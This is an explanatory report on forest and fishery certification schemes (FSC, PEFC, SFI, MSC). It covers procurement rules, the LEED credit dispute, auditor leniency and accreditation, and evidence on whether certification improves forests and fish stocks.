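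Britain also came to rely on PEFC's judgement: in 2010 the government's assessors stopped separately reviewing the national schemes that PEFC had endorsed. The current *Timber Procurement Policy (TPP)* approves FSC, PEFC and Grown in Britain, a smaller domestic scheme. SFI no longer needs separate British approval because PEFC's approval covers it.

### The LEED credit for certified wood

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a rating system for green buildings from the US Green Building Council, a private organisation. A building earns points for its design and materials, and with enough points it gets a gold or platinum rating. For years, only FSC wood could earn LEED's credit for certified wood. According to Entine, the council chose FSC when there was no real alternative, which is plausible because SFI at first had no outside audits or product label. The council kept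 the rule after SFI had both, which Entine attributes partly to hard lobbying by environmental groups.

As a private body, the council was free to name a single label. But this left SFI without a list of faults to correct, which it had been given in Britain. The credit also affected projects that had not chosen LEED voluntarily, since hundreds of American cities required LEED for some buildings. Cities that had never compared forest schemes were in effect favouring one of them.

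The Society of American Foresters called the preference for FSC "neither logical nor scientific", and the machinists' union blamed it for rural unemployment. Entine argued that the credit encouraged builders to import wood over long distances, because only a quarter of North America's certified forest had FSC certificates. He gives no figures for such imports. Builders could also use local SFI wood and forgo the credit, so the effect depends on how much a project needed the point.

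The credit reserved for FSC wood was worth one point, but it mattered to FSC's supporters because companies like Tembec could not count on a higher price for that wood. The credit gave these companies a commercial reason to accept FSC's stricter rules, and equal credit for SFI would have removed that reason.

The timber industry's allies turned to politicians. In 2011, Maine's governor ordered that state buildings use only green building standards that credited SFI and other schemes equally with FSC. In Washington, LEED's opponents gained from a separate dispute over its cost, in which the Defense Department lost permission to spend public money on gold and platinum ratings. Another rating system, Green Globes, recognised SFI and competed with LEED for federal work. Builders and public agencies could now choose a building standard partly by which forest scheme it accepted, so the contest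 between FSC and SFI had spread to the organisations that judged them.

In 2016 the Green Building Council opened a pilot route that let SFI wood count towards the LEED credit. It presented the change mainly as a way to keep illegal timber out of buildings. SFI had won acceptance in Britain by changing its own labelling, whereas in the United States LEED changed its rules after years of political pressure.

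Britain's homes rating system avoided much of this conflict. In 2006, BRE, the organisation behind it, had to decide which forest schemes to recognise, and Roberts reports that it followed the government's assessment. BRE could so answer any complaint by pointing to published criteria and to scores that it had not set itself. The Green Building Council had no comparable outside test.

### European law and the company's own checks

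Britain treats an approved certificate as enough evidence for a government purchase. The European Union has been more cautious in laws that apply to everyone who sells timber. Its Timber Regulation, which took effect in March 2013, outlawed trade in products made from illegally logged wood. Companies that bring timber to market must record its species and country of origin and have a system for assessing and reducing the risk that it was logged illegally. They can use a certificate in that assessment, but they still have to carry it out.

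The EU's Deforestation Regulation, which will replace the Timber Regulation, keeps this principle. It covers wood and several other commodities, including rubber, cocoa and soya, and bars products from land deforested after 2020. A company must collect the coordinates of the land, assess the risk and submit a statement to the authorities. It may use certificates as supporting information, but it remains legally responsible if the product breaks the rules.

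One reason for this caution is that certified products may contain uncertified wood. The British assessors found in 2004 that none of the five schemes could guarantee that the uncertified part came from a sustainable source. A buyer who wants mostly sustainable wood can accept that, but the Deforestation Regulation applies to the whole product. Also, if any certificate gave legal protection, importers would have good reason to look for the one that was easiest to get, and the EU would have to police every scheme to prevent this.

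The regulation entered into force on 29 June 2023, but the EU has twice postponed the date from which companies must comply. The second postponement, in December 2025, moved the deadline to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for most of the smallest.

Certification schemes have adapted by helping companies with the checks. PEFC now certifies companies' systems for meeting the regulation, and a rubber producer became the first in Cambodia to obtain such a certificate, according to Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026). The EU gives private certificates a larger role in other fields. For example, the European Commission has recognised a separate PEFC scheme under the EU's renewable energy law, and 109 companies obtained certificates within six months of its launch.

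### Minimum requirements and what they leave out

A public buyer that accepts every scheme that meets a minimum standard can still improve the market. Even Greenpeace acknowledged in *UK government makes 'clear-cut' decision on timber* that the British policy was helping keep the worst illegal and uncertified timber out of government building projects. At least 26 countries had a timber procurement policy by 2014. Brack (2014) judged in *Promoting Legal and Sustainable Timber* that such policies were increasing the market share of verified wood.

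The drawback is that buyers no longer see differences above the minimum. Britain's current test still uses the scoring from 2004. *Criteria for evaluating forest certification schemes (Category A evidence), 5th edition* (2025) allows a score of 2 on Indigenous and community land rights only if a standard requires free, prior and informed consent. A standard that protects those rights adequately in other ways scores 1 and can still pass if its overall total is high enough. Consent is one of the main differences between FSC and SFI, but a supplier bidding for a British contract gains nothing by offering wood from the scheme that requires it, because the government treats all approved certificates alike.

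A buyer could instead rank the schemes it accepts. Fernholz and colleagues would prefer buyers to treat the schemes equally, but they consider a stated order of preference better than excluding any scheme. Lowe's had such an order in 2000. Seafood buyers face the same choice when they rely on benchmarking, which judges several schemes against the same outside criteria.

Another possibility is to grade the forest itself. The European Commission's *Promoting Closer-to-Nature Forestry in the EU through voluntary forest certification schemes* (2025), a study by outside researchers, looks at labels such as the EU's energy ratings for appliances and Britain's hygiene ratings for restaurants. The study found that products with better grades often sell for more, so a graded forest label might reward owners who do more than the minimum. Such a label would need things to measure, but most of the FSC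 and PEFC standards the study compared in eight EU countries set no measurable targets for matters such as how much dead wood to leave in the forest or how much land to set aside for nature.

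## How forest auditors are chosen and paid, and what certification changes in forests

When a standard sets no measurable target, much depends on the auditor, whom the forest manager chooses and pays.

### How managers choose an auditor

FSC does not set audit fees. It requires auditors to publish a general fee schedule but does not fully enforce this, according to Isman's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Toulouse School of Economics, *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*. Forest managers therefore have to ask for quotes. Isman surveyed managers in 24 languages and collected 387 fees, with a median of about $7,400 a year, or 39 cents a hectare. Managers also told her that they ask managers of other certified forests how strict and competent an auditor is.

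A manager can change auditors every year, but must first correct any major violations that the current auditor has reported. A manager who changes a second time within five years must pay for an extra full audit. These rules make it harder to escape a bad report by switching.

A major violation is a serious failure to meet FSC's core rules, such as monitoring an endangered species too little to protect it. An auditor who finds five or more in one audit must suspend the certificate. If there are fewer, the forest manager has three months to correct them before the auditor checks again. Most corrections are cheap, such as buying missing protective clothing for loggers, but a few limit the harvest and can cost more than $100,000.

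Auditors have some freedom in choosing which criteria to check, and they can't see much of a large forest. In September 2023 SCS Global Services (2023) spent 18.5 person-days on an audit covering almost 700,000 hectares, or one person-day for about every 38,000 hectares. An auditor who wanted to please a client could often do so without lying, by looking where problems were less likely to turn up.

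Auditors sometimes act against the clients who pay them. Earthsight (2026), a campaign group, accused the Brazilian auditor Imaflora of ignoring its own team's recommendation to suspend a timber company called Samise. Imaflora replied that it had suspended the certificate on 1 February 2024, suspended it again in December 2025 and cancelled it on 24 March 2026. Samise must have regained its certificate between the suspensions, so Imaflora was willing to penalize its client but slow to cancel the certificate.

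### How accreditation works in practice

ASI, the body that accredits FSC's auditors, reviews each auditor's documents and inspects its work at least once a year. Its inspectors either accompany an audit or visit the forest afterwards and compare their findings with the auditor's report. In Victoria, Australia, for example, ASI visited 15 sites in 11 forests over three days, including some that local stakeholders had suggested. Forest managers rarely experience such checks, as ASI inspected only 3 per cent of the audits that Isman studied.

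ASI acted fairly quickly against the auditor Quality Austria in 2016, but only after an outside complaint. On 1 January, Quality Austria issued a chain-of-custody certificate to Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian timber company with operations in Romania. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in *Holzindustrie Schweighofer's FSC certifier suspended* (2016) that media, campaigners and government reports had already documented the company's purchases of illegal timber. WWF Austria complained to ASI in March, and on 29 May ASI barred Quality Austria from issuing FSC certificates anywhere in the world for up to six months. The auditor then reviewed its own work, decided that its audit could not have detected violations by the company, and suspended the certificate, as FSC (2016) announced in June.

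Most suspensions are narrower. From 16 June 2014, the audit firm Bureau Veritas could not issue new forest certificates in North or South America, but its 37 existing ones there stayed valid as long as it corrected its faults within six months, according to FSC (2014). In December 2024, ASI suspended the auditor RINA's chain-of-custody accreditation worldwide for six months because external auditors in China had broken FSC's rules. Existing certificates remained valid, according to RINA's *FSC®* page. Keeping certificates valid protects producers from their auditor's failings, but it also weakens the penalty because the auditor can keep its existing clients.

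Auditors can also challenge ASI's decisions. ASI suspended the auditor NEPCon, now called Preferred by Nature, in Russia from 1 December 2016 because it doubted the firm's safeguards for impartiality. The firm disagreed and appealed (Preferred by Nature, 2016), and ASI reversed the decision almost a year later.

An audit firm can lose clients over bad audits even without a worldwide ban. SGS once audited nearly half of all FSC-certified forest, but had lost close to half of that share by 2008, when ASI suspended it in Poland. According to FSC, ASI had found that SGS extended certificates without good reason and failed to stop companies from selling wood as FSC-certified after their certificates lapsed. Preferred by Nature, a competitor, reported the market share figures and linked the decline to ASI's findings. New audit firms were also entering the market, so some clients may have left for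 other reasons.

SGS was in trouble again in January 2011, when an audit that FSC had ordered recommended suspending it in Brazil. According to the campaign group World Rainforest Movement, journalists had complained about SGS's certification of the pulp company Veracel.

FSC reports that ASI now finds fewer major faults in auditors' work than it did a decade ago, and takes this as a sign of improvement. But ASI changed its method over the same period and now concentrates on cases it considers risky, so the earlier and later figures may not be comparable.

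### What happens when a scheme excludes lenient auditors

Isman's thesis is the best evidence on whether managers look for lenient auditors. She collected public audit reports from regions with about a third of all FSC certificates, covering forests that had held a certificate for at least one year between 2015 and 2019. This gave her 6,250 yearly decisions and the results of 3,810 audits. A quarter of the audits reported at least one major violation. She could not do the same for PEFC, which does not publish audit results.

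A simple count of violations would not show which auditors are strict, because a strict auditor may attract well-run forests and so find little wrong. Isman therefore estimated how many violations a reference auditor would have reported in each forest, given its size, type, country and other characteristics. Her model treats the expected number of reports as a product:

reported violations = auditor's relative rigour × violations the reference auditor would report

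If the reference auditor would report two violations in a forest and another auditor would report one, the second auditor's relative rigour is 0.5. Isman added a statistical correction for unobserved differences between forests, such as the manager's commitment, that might affect both the choice of auditor and the number of violations.

She found that the most lenient auditor reported only about a third as many violations as the strictest in comparable forests. By her count, ASI had suspended only two of the large auditors from forest work in at least one region between 2011 and 2020, and both were among the three most lenient. Auditors also reported 121 per cent more violations when ASI inspected the audit. They may be lax in ordinary audits or unusually careful in inspected ones, but in either case a typical audit is less thorough than the ones ASI sees.

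The model has three stages: auditors set their prices, managers decide whether to certify and with whom, and auditors report violations. Isman solved the model from the last stage to the first, with managers anticipating the later reports when they choose. ASI inspects auditors more often in some regions and years than in others, which makes the same auditor stricter in some places. Isman used this variation to estimate how much managers dislike strictness.

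On average, managers would pay about $4,100 more a year, roughly 40 per cent of the average fee, for an auditor one standard deviation more lenient than its competitors. They valued staying with their current auditor almost as much, at about $3,500, and forests changed auditors in only 3 per cent of the yearly decisions. Leniency therefore matters mainly when a manager first chooses an auditor or has to find a new one.

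Isman used these estimates to simulate what would happen if FSC excluded the most lenient auditors. She measured quality by the number of major violations that auditors would report, because managers have to correct them. She counted forests that drop out as zero. For comparison, she simulated keeping the most lenient auditors but making them as strict as the next most lenient one in each region.

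| Auditors affected | Certified forests if excluded | Overall quality if excluded | Certified forests if made stricter | Overall quality if made stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | −5.9% | +2.5% | −1.2% | +0.7% |
| Two most lenient | −12.9% | +3.7% | −5.9% | +3.3% |
| Three most lenient | −15.1% | +4.9% | −10.7% | +7.9% |

Excluding an auditor drives away more forests than making it stricter, because its clients have to switch auditors and some give up certification instead. Some of those that switch end up with an auditor stricter than the next most lenient one. When FSC excludes the one or two most lenient auditors, the gain from these stricter audits outweighs the extra drop-outs, so exclusion raises overall quality more than making the same auditors stricter would. When FSC excludes the three most lenient, the extra drop-outs outweigh the gain.

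If FSC could raise the minimum level of rigour worldwide, overall quality would rise by at most 12 per cent, with the minimum at about 2.6 times its present level. Beyond about 3.5 times, so many forests would leave the scheme that overall quality would be lower than it is now.

Isman also estimates that excluding the most lenient auditor would bring a total benefit of about $23 million. This figure deserves little weight, because it depends almost entirely on surveys in which shoppers said they would pay 10 per cent more for certified wood.

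The simulations also assume that the remaining auditors would not change their behaviour. Some might instead become stricter for fear of being next, which would improve their audits but drive away more forests.

Another chapter of the thesis found a similar trade-off when FSC tightened the standard itself. In 2014 FSC began requiring certified forests to preserve at least 80 per cent of their large undisturbed areas. Russian logging concessions that contained such areas then became less likely to obtain or keep a certificate than those without them. Isman and her co-authors found signs of better conservation in the forests that stayed certified, but no reduction in tree loss within the undisturbed areas.

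Earthsight has proposed a more radical change: having a central fund pay auditors and assign them to forests at random. Isman notes that random assignment usually works well where inspection is compulsory. But under a voluntary scheme, managers assigned a strict auditor could leave, and she cannot tell from her data how many would.

### ForestEthics' comparison of FSC and SFI audits

All the auditors in Isman's study applied FSC's standard. ForestEthics, which had campaigned against SFI's label for years, released a comparison of FSC and SFI audits in January 2015. The report, *Peeling Back the Eco-Labels*, used ten years of public audit reports from companies across Canada.

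On average, FSC audit teams were 76 per cent larger than SFI teams and spent almost three times as many auditor days on each audit, according to Pulp & Paper Canada's *ForestEthics says SFI certification program lacks rigour* (2015). FSC auditors reported four times as many major violations as SFI auditors and six times as many minor ones. More than half of the SFI reports, but none of the FSC reports, left out relevant data. Kaye adds in *SFI Releases New Sustainable Forestry Standards, NGO Says Not So Fast* that almost a quarter of FSC's auditors came from Indigenous groups, compared with none of SFI's.

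The figures on time and staffing are more informative than the violation counts. FSC auditors may report more violations because they look harder, because FSC's standard has more requirements, or because the forests differ. ForestEthics' averages do not separate these explanations, which Isman's model was built to do.

SFI usually answers such criticism, as it did in the Competition Bureau case, by saying that independent auditors turn down companies that fall short. It has also objected to a later comparison with FSC because the comparison used a draft FSC standard, according to a rebuttal on BuildingGreen. That objection would not apply to ForestEthics' figures, which came from completed audits.

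### Does certification change forests?

Selection bias can make certification look effective when it has changed nothing, because well-run forests can get a certificate more easily. If certified forests lose 1 per cent of their trees a year and uncertified forests lose 2 per cent, certification may have halved the losses, or the certified forests may have been losing only 1 per cent before they were certified.

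The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Isman cites studies in which forests that were later certified had been losing at least as many trees as others. Researchers try to correct for both biases by matching each certified forest with a similar uncertified one, and often by comparing how the two change over time. Matching cannot fully account for unrecorded factors, such as a manager's attitude to conservation.

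Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues summarise earlier research in their 2025 analysis, *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* The studies in the table all used matching.

| Place | Scheme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | FSC | No reduction in deforestation |
| Sweden | FSC and PEFC | No reduction in forest degradation |
| Peru | FSC | No difference in one study; 0.1% less forest loss in one of three regions in another |
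| Cameroon | FSC | 0.03% less forest loss in one of four regions |
| Chile | FSC | 13% less conversion of natural forest to plantations |
| Indonesia | FSC | Less forest loss in villages with certified logging |
| Brazilian Amazon | FSC | Lower likelihood of deforestation |

The Mexican result may partly reflect what auditors there asked companies to change. Isman cites a review of audits of 35 Mexican forests, in which most violations were social, economic or legal rather than environmental. Correcting them could help workers and neighbours without reducing forest loss. In much of the tropics, farming also causes more forest loss than logging does, and certifying a logging company has little influence on farmers. In Chile, by contrast, the companies that FSC certified had more direct control over the conversion of forest to plantations.

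Tree cover is also a crude measure of logging. In Gabon, researchers found narrower roads and logging trails in certified forests, a difference that satellite images could easily miss. But closer inspection does not always show a benefit from certification. In northern Russia, certified and uncertified sites had similar harvests and similar amounts of large-scale clearcutting.

Dröge and colleagues used satellite data from 2005 to 2019 to test whether certification reduced tree cover loss across more than 113 countries, allowing for differences in income, population and corruption. Countries with more certified forest did not lose significantly less tree cover, whether the certificates came from FSC or PEFC. Two earlier comparisons of countries had found that FSC certification helped, but they relied on forest figures self-reported by governments.

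However, even a large improvement in certified forests might not show up in a national average, because FSC covered only about 5 per cent of the world's forest in 2019 and PEFC about 8 per cent. About 85 per cent of certified forest is in Europe and North America, where permanent deforestation is less of a problem than in the tropics.

### Evidence on the less demanding schemes

PEFC and its member schemes have been studied much less than FSC. The Swedish study found no effect from either FSC or PEFC certification. One of the two earlier country comparisons, which covered 87 countries, linked FSC but not PEFC to lower deforestation. None of the studies that Dröge and colleagues review isolates the effect of SFI, although it is the largest scheme in North America. SFI's critics and supporters therefore have no measurements of whether it benefits forests or how its effects compare with FSC's.

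The schemes are hard to evaluate partly because access to data is limited. PEFC does not publish audit results, and Dröge and colleagues could not get detailed public maps of certified forests for either scheme. When a scheme discloses less, researchers can produce fewer results about it, whether favourable or unfavourable.

Campaigners have supplied some of the missing evidence by documenting individual cases. *On the Ground 2011* (2011) collected controversies involving PEFC-endorsed schemes, including SFI, and attributed them to weak standards and inadequate audits. Cases chosen because something went wrong cannot show how common such failures are or whether uncertified forests fare worse.

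Such cases can still undermine a claim that certification guarantees good forestry. In March 2026 Friends of the Earth and the Malaysian think tank RimbaWatch reported that timber certified under Malaysia's PEFC-endorsed scheme could be linked to deforestation and violations of Indigenous rights. Friends of the Earth then complained to Britain's Advertising Standards Authority about PEFC's British website. *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (Speare-Cole, 2026) reports that PEFC agreed to revise its claims.

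## The Marine Stewardship Council and the dispute over what it certifies

Fisheries are harder to audit than forests. An auditor can inspect the stumps in a logged forest, but has to rely on scientists' estimates of how many fish are left in the sea. Several fleets often share one stock, so a careful fleet may fail to qualify because of what the others do, as Gulbrandsen (2009) explains in *The emergence and effectiveness of the Marine Stewardship Council*.

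### How WWF and Unilever started MSC

The cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed in 1992 after decades of overfishing, and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs. Unilever, then the world's largest buyer of frozen fish, asked scientists whether its North Sea supplies were at risk too. According to *The Marine Stewardship Council* (2013), a book chapter on the scheme's origins, Greenpeace was also pressing the company to stop selling products made with fish oil. Some of that oil came from North Sea sandeels, which seals and seabirds eat.

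WWF had tried for years to get governments to act on overfishing, with little success. Its oceans staff heard about FSC from colleagues and decided to try the same model for fisheries. WWF and Unilever announced the plan in 1996 and launched MSC in 1997. WWF contributed expertise and credibility, and Unilever bought enough fish to create a market for certified products.

The founders promised to give up control of MSC within two years. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline (2019), in *Controversy Over Voluntary Environmental Standards*, note that Unilever's competitors would not otherwise have accepted the label. A board of trustees took charge in March 1998, and the founders' funding ended that June. MSC dates its independence to 1999 in *20 years of the MSC* (2018), but Gulbrandsen dates it to July 1998.

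### A board instead of voting chambers

MSC copied FSC's label, its outside auditors and its tracking of products through the supply chain, but not the three chambers in which FSC's members vote. ICSF's *Focus*, an early article about the project, describes the planned council as a "membership body", but power went to a board of trustees instead. After complaints about bureaucracy and secrecy, MSC reformed its governance in 2001 and created a stakeholder council, but the board kept the final say. Gulbrandsen attributes the board's control to MSC's wish to avoid the slow decisions that membership sometimes caused at FSC.

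The board now has at most nine trustees. They appoint new trustees and choose the members of MSC's two advisory bodies, according to the Marine Stewardship Council. The Stakeholder Advisory Council reserves six of its 17 seats for the seafood industry, six for conservationists and two for retailers and other buyers, but it can only advise. *Transparency in Nonstate Certification* (2010) concludes that MSC consults people as a means to an end, whereas FSC values consultation for its own sake. More than 300 organisations and individuals took part, without a vote, in the talks on MSC's first standard.

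Several groups felt shut out of MSC. Nordic governments questioned whether a private body had the right to govern fish stocks, and MSC treated governments like any other stakeholder. Swedish fishers distrusted Unilever's role and helped develop a national label instead. Campaigners for small-scale fishers wanted the standard to cover working conditions and livelihoods, but MSC limited it to fishing and the environment. Fisheries in poorer countries often lacked the money and scientific data for an assessment, and by 2008 only three had a certificate. Even when a developing country took part, the benefits could be uneven. Ponte found in *The Marine Stewardship Council and developing countries* that the certification of South African hake left out black-owned fishing groups.

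The Nordic governments asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to take up fish labelling, and in 2005 it issued guidelines for private schemes. The guidelines required a scheme to separate the writing of standards from the accreditation of auditors. MSC welcomed them and by September 2006 had handed accreditation to ASI, which already worked for FSC. Gulbrandsen thinks this strengthened MSC, because potential rivals now had a harder standard to match.

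### How a fishery can pass with a weak score

MSC's standard has three principles. The fish stock must be healthy, the fishery must do little harm to the rest of the ecosystem, and management must be effective and respect the law. The auditor scores the fishery out of 100 on indicators under each principle. To pass, the fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle. If it scores at least 60 but below 80 on an indicator, the auditor sets a condition, and the fishery normally has up to five years to raise the score to 80.

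Imagine a fishery whose stock has shrunk, so that it scores only 64 for the state of the stock. In 2012 this indicator carried a quarter of the weight under the first principle. If the fishery averages 88 on the other three-quarters, which concern matters such as its plans for controlling the catch, its result is:

(0.25 × 64) + (0.75 × 88) = 82

The fishery passes the first principle. If it passes the other two, it can use the same label as a fishery with perfect scores.

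Two Canadian swordfish fleets also received the same label, though their methods differ greatly in what else they catch. One fleet uses harpoons, catches nothing else by accident, and received a perfect score on the ecosystem principle. The other uses longlines, which carry many baited hooks. It caught 20,000 swordfish a year and also hooked about 100,000 sharks, 1,200 loggerhead turtles and 170 leatherback turtles. It barely passed the ecosystem principle, with six conditions. The harpoon fishers had sought certification partly to show customers that their method was better.

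In MSC's early years, each audit team wrote its own indicators. Gulbrandsen describes a study of the first 22 certified fisheries, in which one of the two main audit firms consistently gave higher ecosystem scores than the other. In July 2008 MSC introduced a new assessment method to make scoring more consistent. The method had 31 indicators by 2011 and has had 28 since 2015, but the pass marks stayed at 60 and 80.

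### Who pays, and whether it makes MSC lenient

As in forestry, producers choose and pay their auditors. According to Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline, an assessment costs between $20,000 for a small community fishery and $300,000 for a large industrial one, and each annual audit typically adds 15 to 20 per cent of the initial price.

MSC receives none of this money. It charges companies an annual fee based on their sales of certified fish, and collects royalties on consumer products that carry its logo, starting at 0.5 per cent of their wholesale value. Licensing provided 7 per cent of MSC's budget in 2006, 49 per cent in 2011 and 76 per cent in 2016–17, when the budget was £19.9 million. Royalties have probably kept growing since then. Sales of labelled seafood reached a record 1.5 million tonnes in 2025–26, worth more than $16 billion, according to MSC's *Annual report 2026 summary* (2026).

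Critics see two reasons for leniency here. First, as in forestry, generous auditors may win more clients. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010), Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues warned that such auditors can also expect to profit from the annual audits that follow. Second, MSC itself loses royalties whenever a large fishery fails or leaves. Wijen and Chiroleu-Assouline call this a design flaw and suspect that MSC may have overlooked violations to protect its income. FSC's turnover-based fees create a similar incentive.

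But auditors' incentive to please clients does not prove that they acted on it. The fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and the lawyer Alexander Proelss read more than 100 assessments and related documents for *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (2012), and had what they admit was a feeling that auditors bent the rules for clients. The difference between the two audit firms' ecosystem scores is stronger evidence, though vague criteria could explain it just as well as a wish to please clients.

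Auditors also appear to turn fisheries away. Before a public assessment, a fishery goes through a confidential preliminary one. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) reports that 447 fisheries had applied for preliminary assessment by 2012, and that auditors had advised 55 per cent of them not to go further. An auditor that gives this advice gives up the fee for a full assessment, at least for a while. But because the process is confidential, outsiders cannot check whether auditors turned away the right fisheries.

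As its formal safeguard, MSC keeps licensing separate from auditing and accreditation. A subsidiary handles the licensing, but it is only partly separate from MSC, since MSC's chair and chief executive both sit on the subsidiary's board.

MSC's more interesting defence is that it "very consciously allows fisheries to qualify" without scoring 80 on everything, because it wants them to improve from 60 to 80 after they join. It also puts 5 per cent of its royalties into a fund for research and improvements, which has awarded £9 million since 2019, including money from donors. Helping fisheries improve is a coherent aim, but it fits badly with a label that MSC once promoted as "the best environmental choice in seafood", which a shopper would reasonably take to mean that the fishery was already good.

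### Objections to certificates

Anyone who took part in an assessment can formally object if the auditor decides to certify the fishery. Under the rules in force in 2012, an objector had 15 days after the final report to file. MSC then chose an adjudicator, typically a lawyer, from its own list. Objecting cost up to £15,000 until August 2010, when MSC lowered the maximum to £5,000.

An objector has to show that the auditor made a serious mistake in the procedure or the facts, ignored important information, or gave a score that "no reasonable certification body" could have given. The adjudicator does not decide whether the fishery is sustainable. If the objector succeeds, the adjudicator sends the case back to the auditor, which still makes the final decision.

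*A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) covers all 19 objections that the MSC had received. Most came from conservation groups, including Greenpeace, Oceana and several branches of WWF, which co-founded the MSC. Tuna industry groups objected to a Pacific skipjack fishery. The Danish Society for Nature Conservation gave up an objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost.

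Only one of the 19 objections, from the government body Marine Scotland, stopped a certificate. It concerned mackerel caught by Faroese boats. The Faroe Islands had left international talks on the shared stock and set their own catch limit. Fisheries certified despite objections made up 12 per cent of the certified fisheries with available data but 35 per cent of their catch, so the disputes involved some of MSC's largest clients.

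Christian and colleagues conclude that MSC's principles are too loose and that auditors and adjudicators interpret them too generously. Several of these researchers worked for organisations that had filed the objections, so they had a stake in the outcome. The low success rate of objections is also ambiguous, because the legal standard is so high that an objection can fail even when the objector is right about the fishery.

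The details of individual cases are more persuasive. Objectors to the Gulf of Alaska pollock fishery pointed out that courts had found it in breach of national law. The MSC later explained that its requirement of "respect for laws" was different from compliance with laws. For Pacific hake, managers set record catch limits in 2008 over the written dissent of Canadian scientists. A new stock estimate in 2009 supported the dissenters, but the adjudicator held that the auditor could ignore it because it had come out during the assessment.

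The hake case also shows how much the assessment of a stock depends on the target used. Christian and colleagues wrote that the stock was still below its target of 40 per cent of its unfished size. Gutiérrez and colleagues, using data up to 2010, put the same stock at 75 per cent above the size they considered the target.

### What counts as overfished

A lightly fished stock stays large but yields a small catch, while a very heavily fished one has too few fish left to produce the next generation. A stock can provide the largest catch year after year at a size between these extremes, usually 20 to 50 per cent of its unfished size. Scientists call this size BMSY, the biomass that produces the maximum sustainable yield. FMSY is the fishing rate that would keep the stock near that size.

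Froese and Proelss classed a stock as overfished if fishing had reduced it below BMSY, and as subject to overfishing if the fishing rate was above FMSY. They ignored differences of up to 10 per cent to allow for uncertain estimates. They found no adequate recent information for 11 per cent of MSC's certified stocks. Of the rest, 31 per cent were both overfished and subject to overfishing.

Six scientists, including MSC staff and advisers, replied in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss "Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood"*. Agnew and his co-authors examined 45 certified stocks and found that none was overfished. They classed a stock as overfished only if it was below a lower limit, at which it may struggle to reproduce. A common default for this limit is half of BMSY. A stock at 70 per cent of BMSY would therefore be overfished according to Froese and Proelss, but "depleted"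 and in need of rebuilding according to MSC.

FAO's guidelines support MSC's usage. Froese and Proelss replied in *Is a stock overfished if it is depleted by overfishing?* that the guidelines are not binding, whereas treaties oblige countries to keep stocks at, or restore them to, a size that can produce the maximum sustainable yield. They also pointed out that in the rebuttal's own figures, 12 of the 45 stocks (27 per cent) were below BMSY and fishing on seven (16 per cent) exceeded FMSY.

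The dispute is therefore only partly about terminology. Both sides agree on what overfishing means, and MSC accepts that it sometimes certifies a stock while overfishing continues, if the management plan is expected to keep the stock at BMSY or let it recover. They also disagree about the data. According to the rebuttal, Froese and Proelss used unrealistic estimates of BMSY, but they reply that it does not identify any wrong estimate. The rebuttal covered only 45 of the 71 stocks they had examined, and the stocks with good enough data for its analysis may well have been better managed than the rest.

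North Sea saithe, a relative of cod, shows why the definition matters. Gutiérrez and colleagues put the stock at 37 per cent of BMSY in 2010, with fishing 27 per cent above the sustainable rate. They nevertheless described the stock as well above its limit. Managers had set that limit at only about 20 per cent of BMSY, according to Froese and Proelss. An auditor who relies on the managers' limit can find such a stock acceptable, however low that limit is.

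### How certified stocks compare with others

Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones, including 25 that auditors had advised against putting forward for full certification.

| | Certified | All uncertified | Advised not to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above BMSY | 74% | 44% | 16% |
| Fishing rate below the sustainable maximum | 82% | 65% | 52% |
| Below BMSY and fished too fast | 9% | 28% | 44% |

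Even a well-managed stock may fall below BMSY about half the time if managers aim for exactly that size, because the number of young fish varies from year to year. By this measure, the certified stocks did well. The last row is a stricter test of management, because managers are supposed to reduce fishing when a stock is low. Certified stocks were about a third as likely as uncertified ones to fail that test.

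Six of the study's authors worked for MSC and three more were its unpaid advisers. *Correction* (2019), by Gutiérrez and colleagues, explains that the employees' jobs had been declared but the journal omitted the declaration by mistake. It adds that another author, Ray Hilborn, had received research funding from seafood companies and environmental groups, and had previously earned income from two MSC-approved audit firms. These connections are a reason for caution, but the study's main finding agrees with that of MSC's critics. Froese and Proelss found healthy stocks three to four times as common among certified seafood as among all stocks, and despite their criticism they advised shoppers to buy certified seafood.

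The comparison is weaker evidence on whether certification helped the fish. Certified and uncertified stocks had already diverged in the 1980s, long before the MSC existed, so the label mostly identified fisheries that were already well run. The same selection bias complicates research on forests. The label can still help a shopper who wants fish from a healthy stock, as long as it is accurate. That accuracy depends partly on the supply chain. Christian and colleagues cite DNA tests on 36 samples labeled as certified Patagonian toothfish, of which some came from outside the certified population and three were a different species.

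### Whether fisheries improve after certification

MSC's case for certifying imperfect fisheries depends on those fisheries improving, and the early evidence that they did was thin. Froese and Proelss found 12 stocks that were below BMSY when MSC certified them. Six had grown since, two had barely changed and four had shrunk. A study that MSC commissioned in 2011 found that 9 per cent of fisheries had raised their stock score from below 80 to at least 80, while another 9 per cent had dropped below 80. The study attributed the declines to changes in the scoring method, and found that the greatest potential for change came before certification, while fisheries were trying to qualify. If so, the entry requirement may do more good than the conditions fisheries must meet afterwards.

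MSC now reports much more progress. Its *Annual report 2025 summary* (2025) counts 558 improvements by certified fisheries over three years, including 213 that benefited fish stocks or the rules for harvesting them. The total does not show how large the improvements were or how many would have happened without MSC.

Later research on European stocks was less encouraging. *Assessment of MSC-certified fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic* (Opitz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) examined 31 certified stocks and found that fleets were overexploiting 11 of them, or 52 per cent of those with data, in the first year of certification. Froese co-wrote the paper, so it was not a fully independent check of the earlier result.

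Fisheries can lose their certificates. The Iberian sardine fishery's certificate was suspended in January 2012 after an annual audit found that the stock had fallen below its limit. In April, just as Froese and Proelss's paper went to press, further suspensions affected four more of the stocks they had studied.

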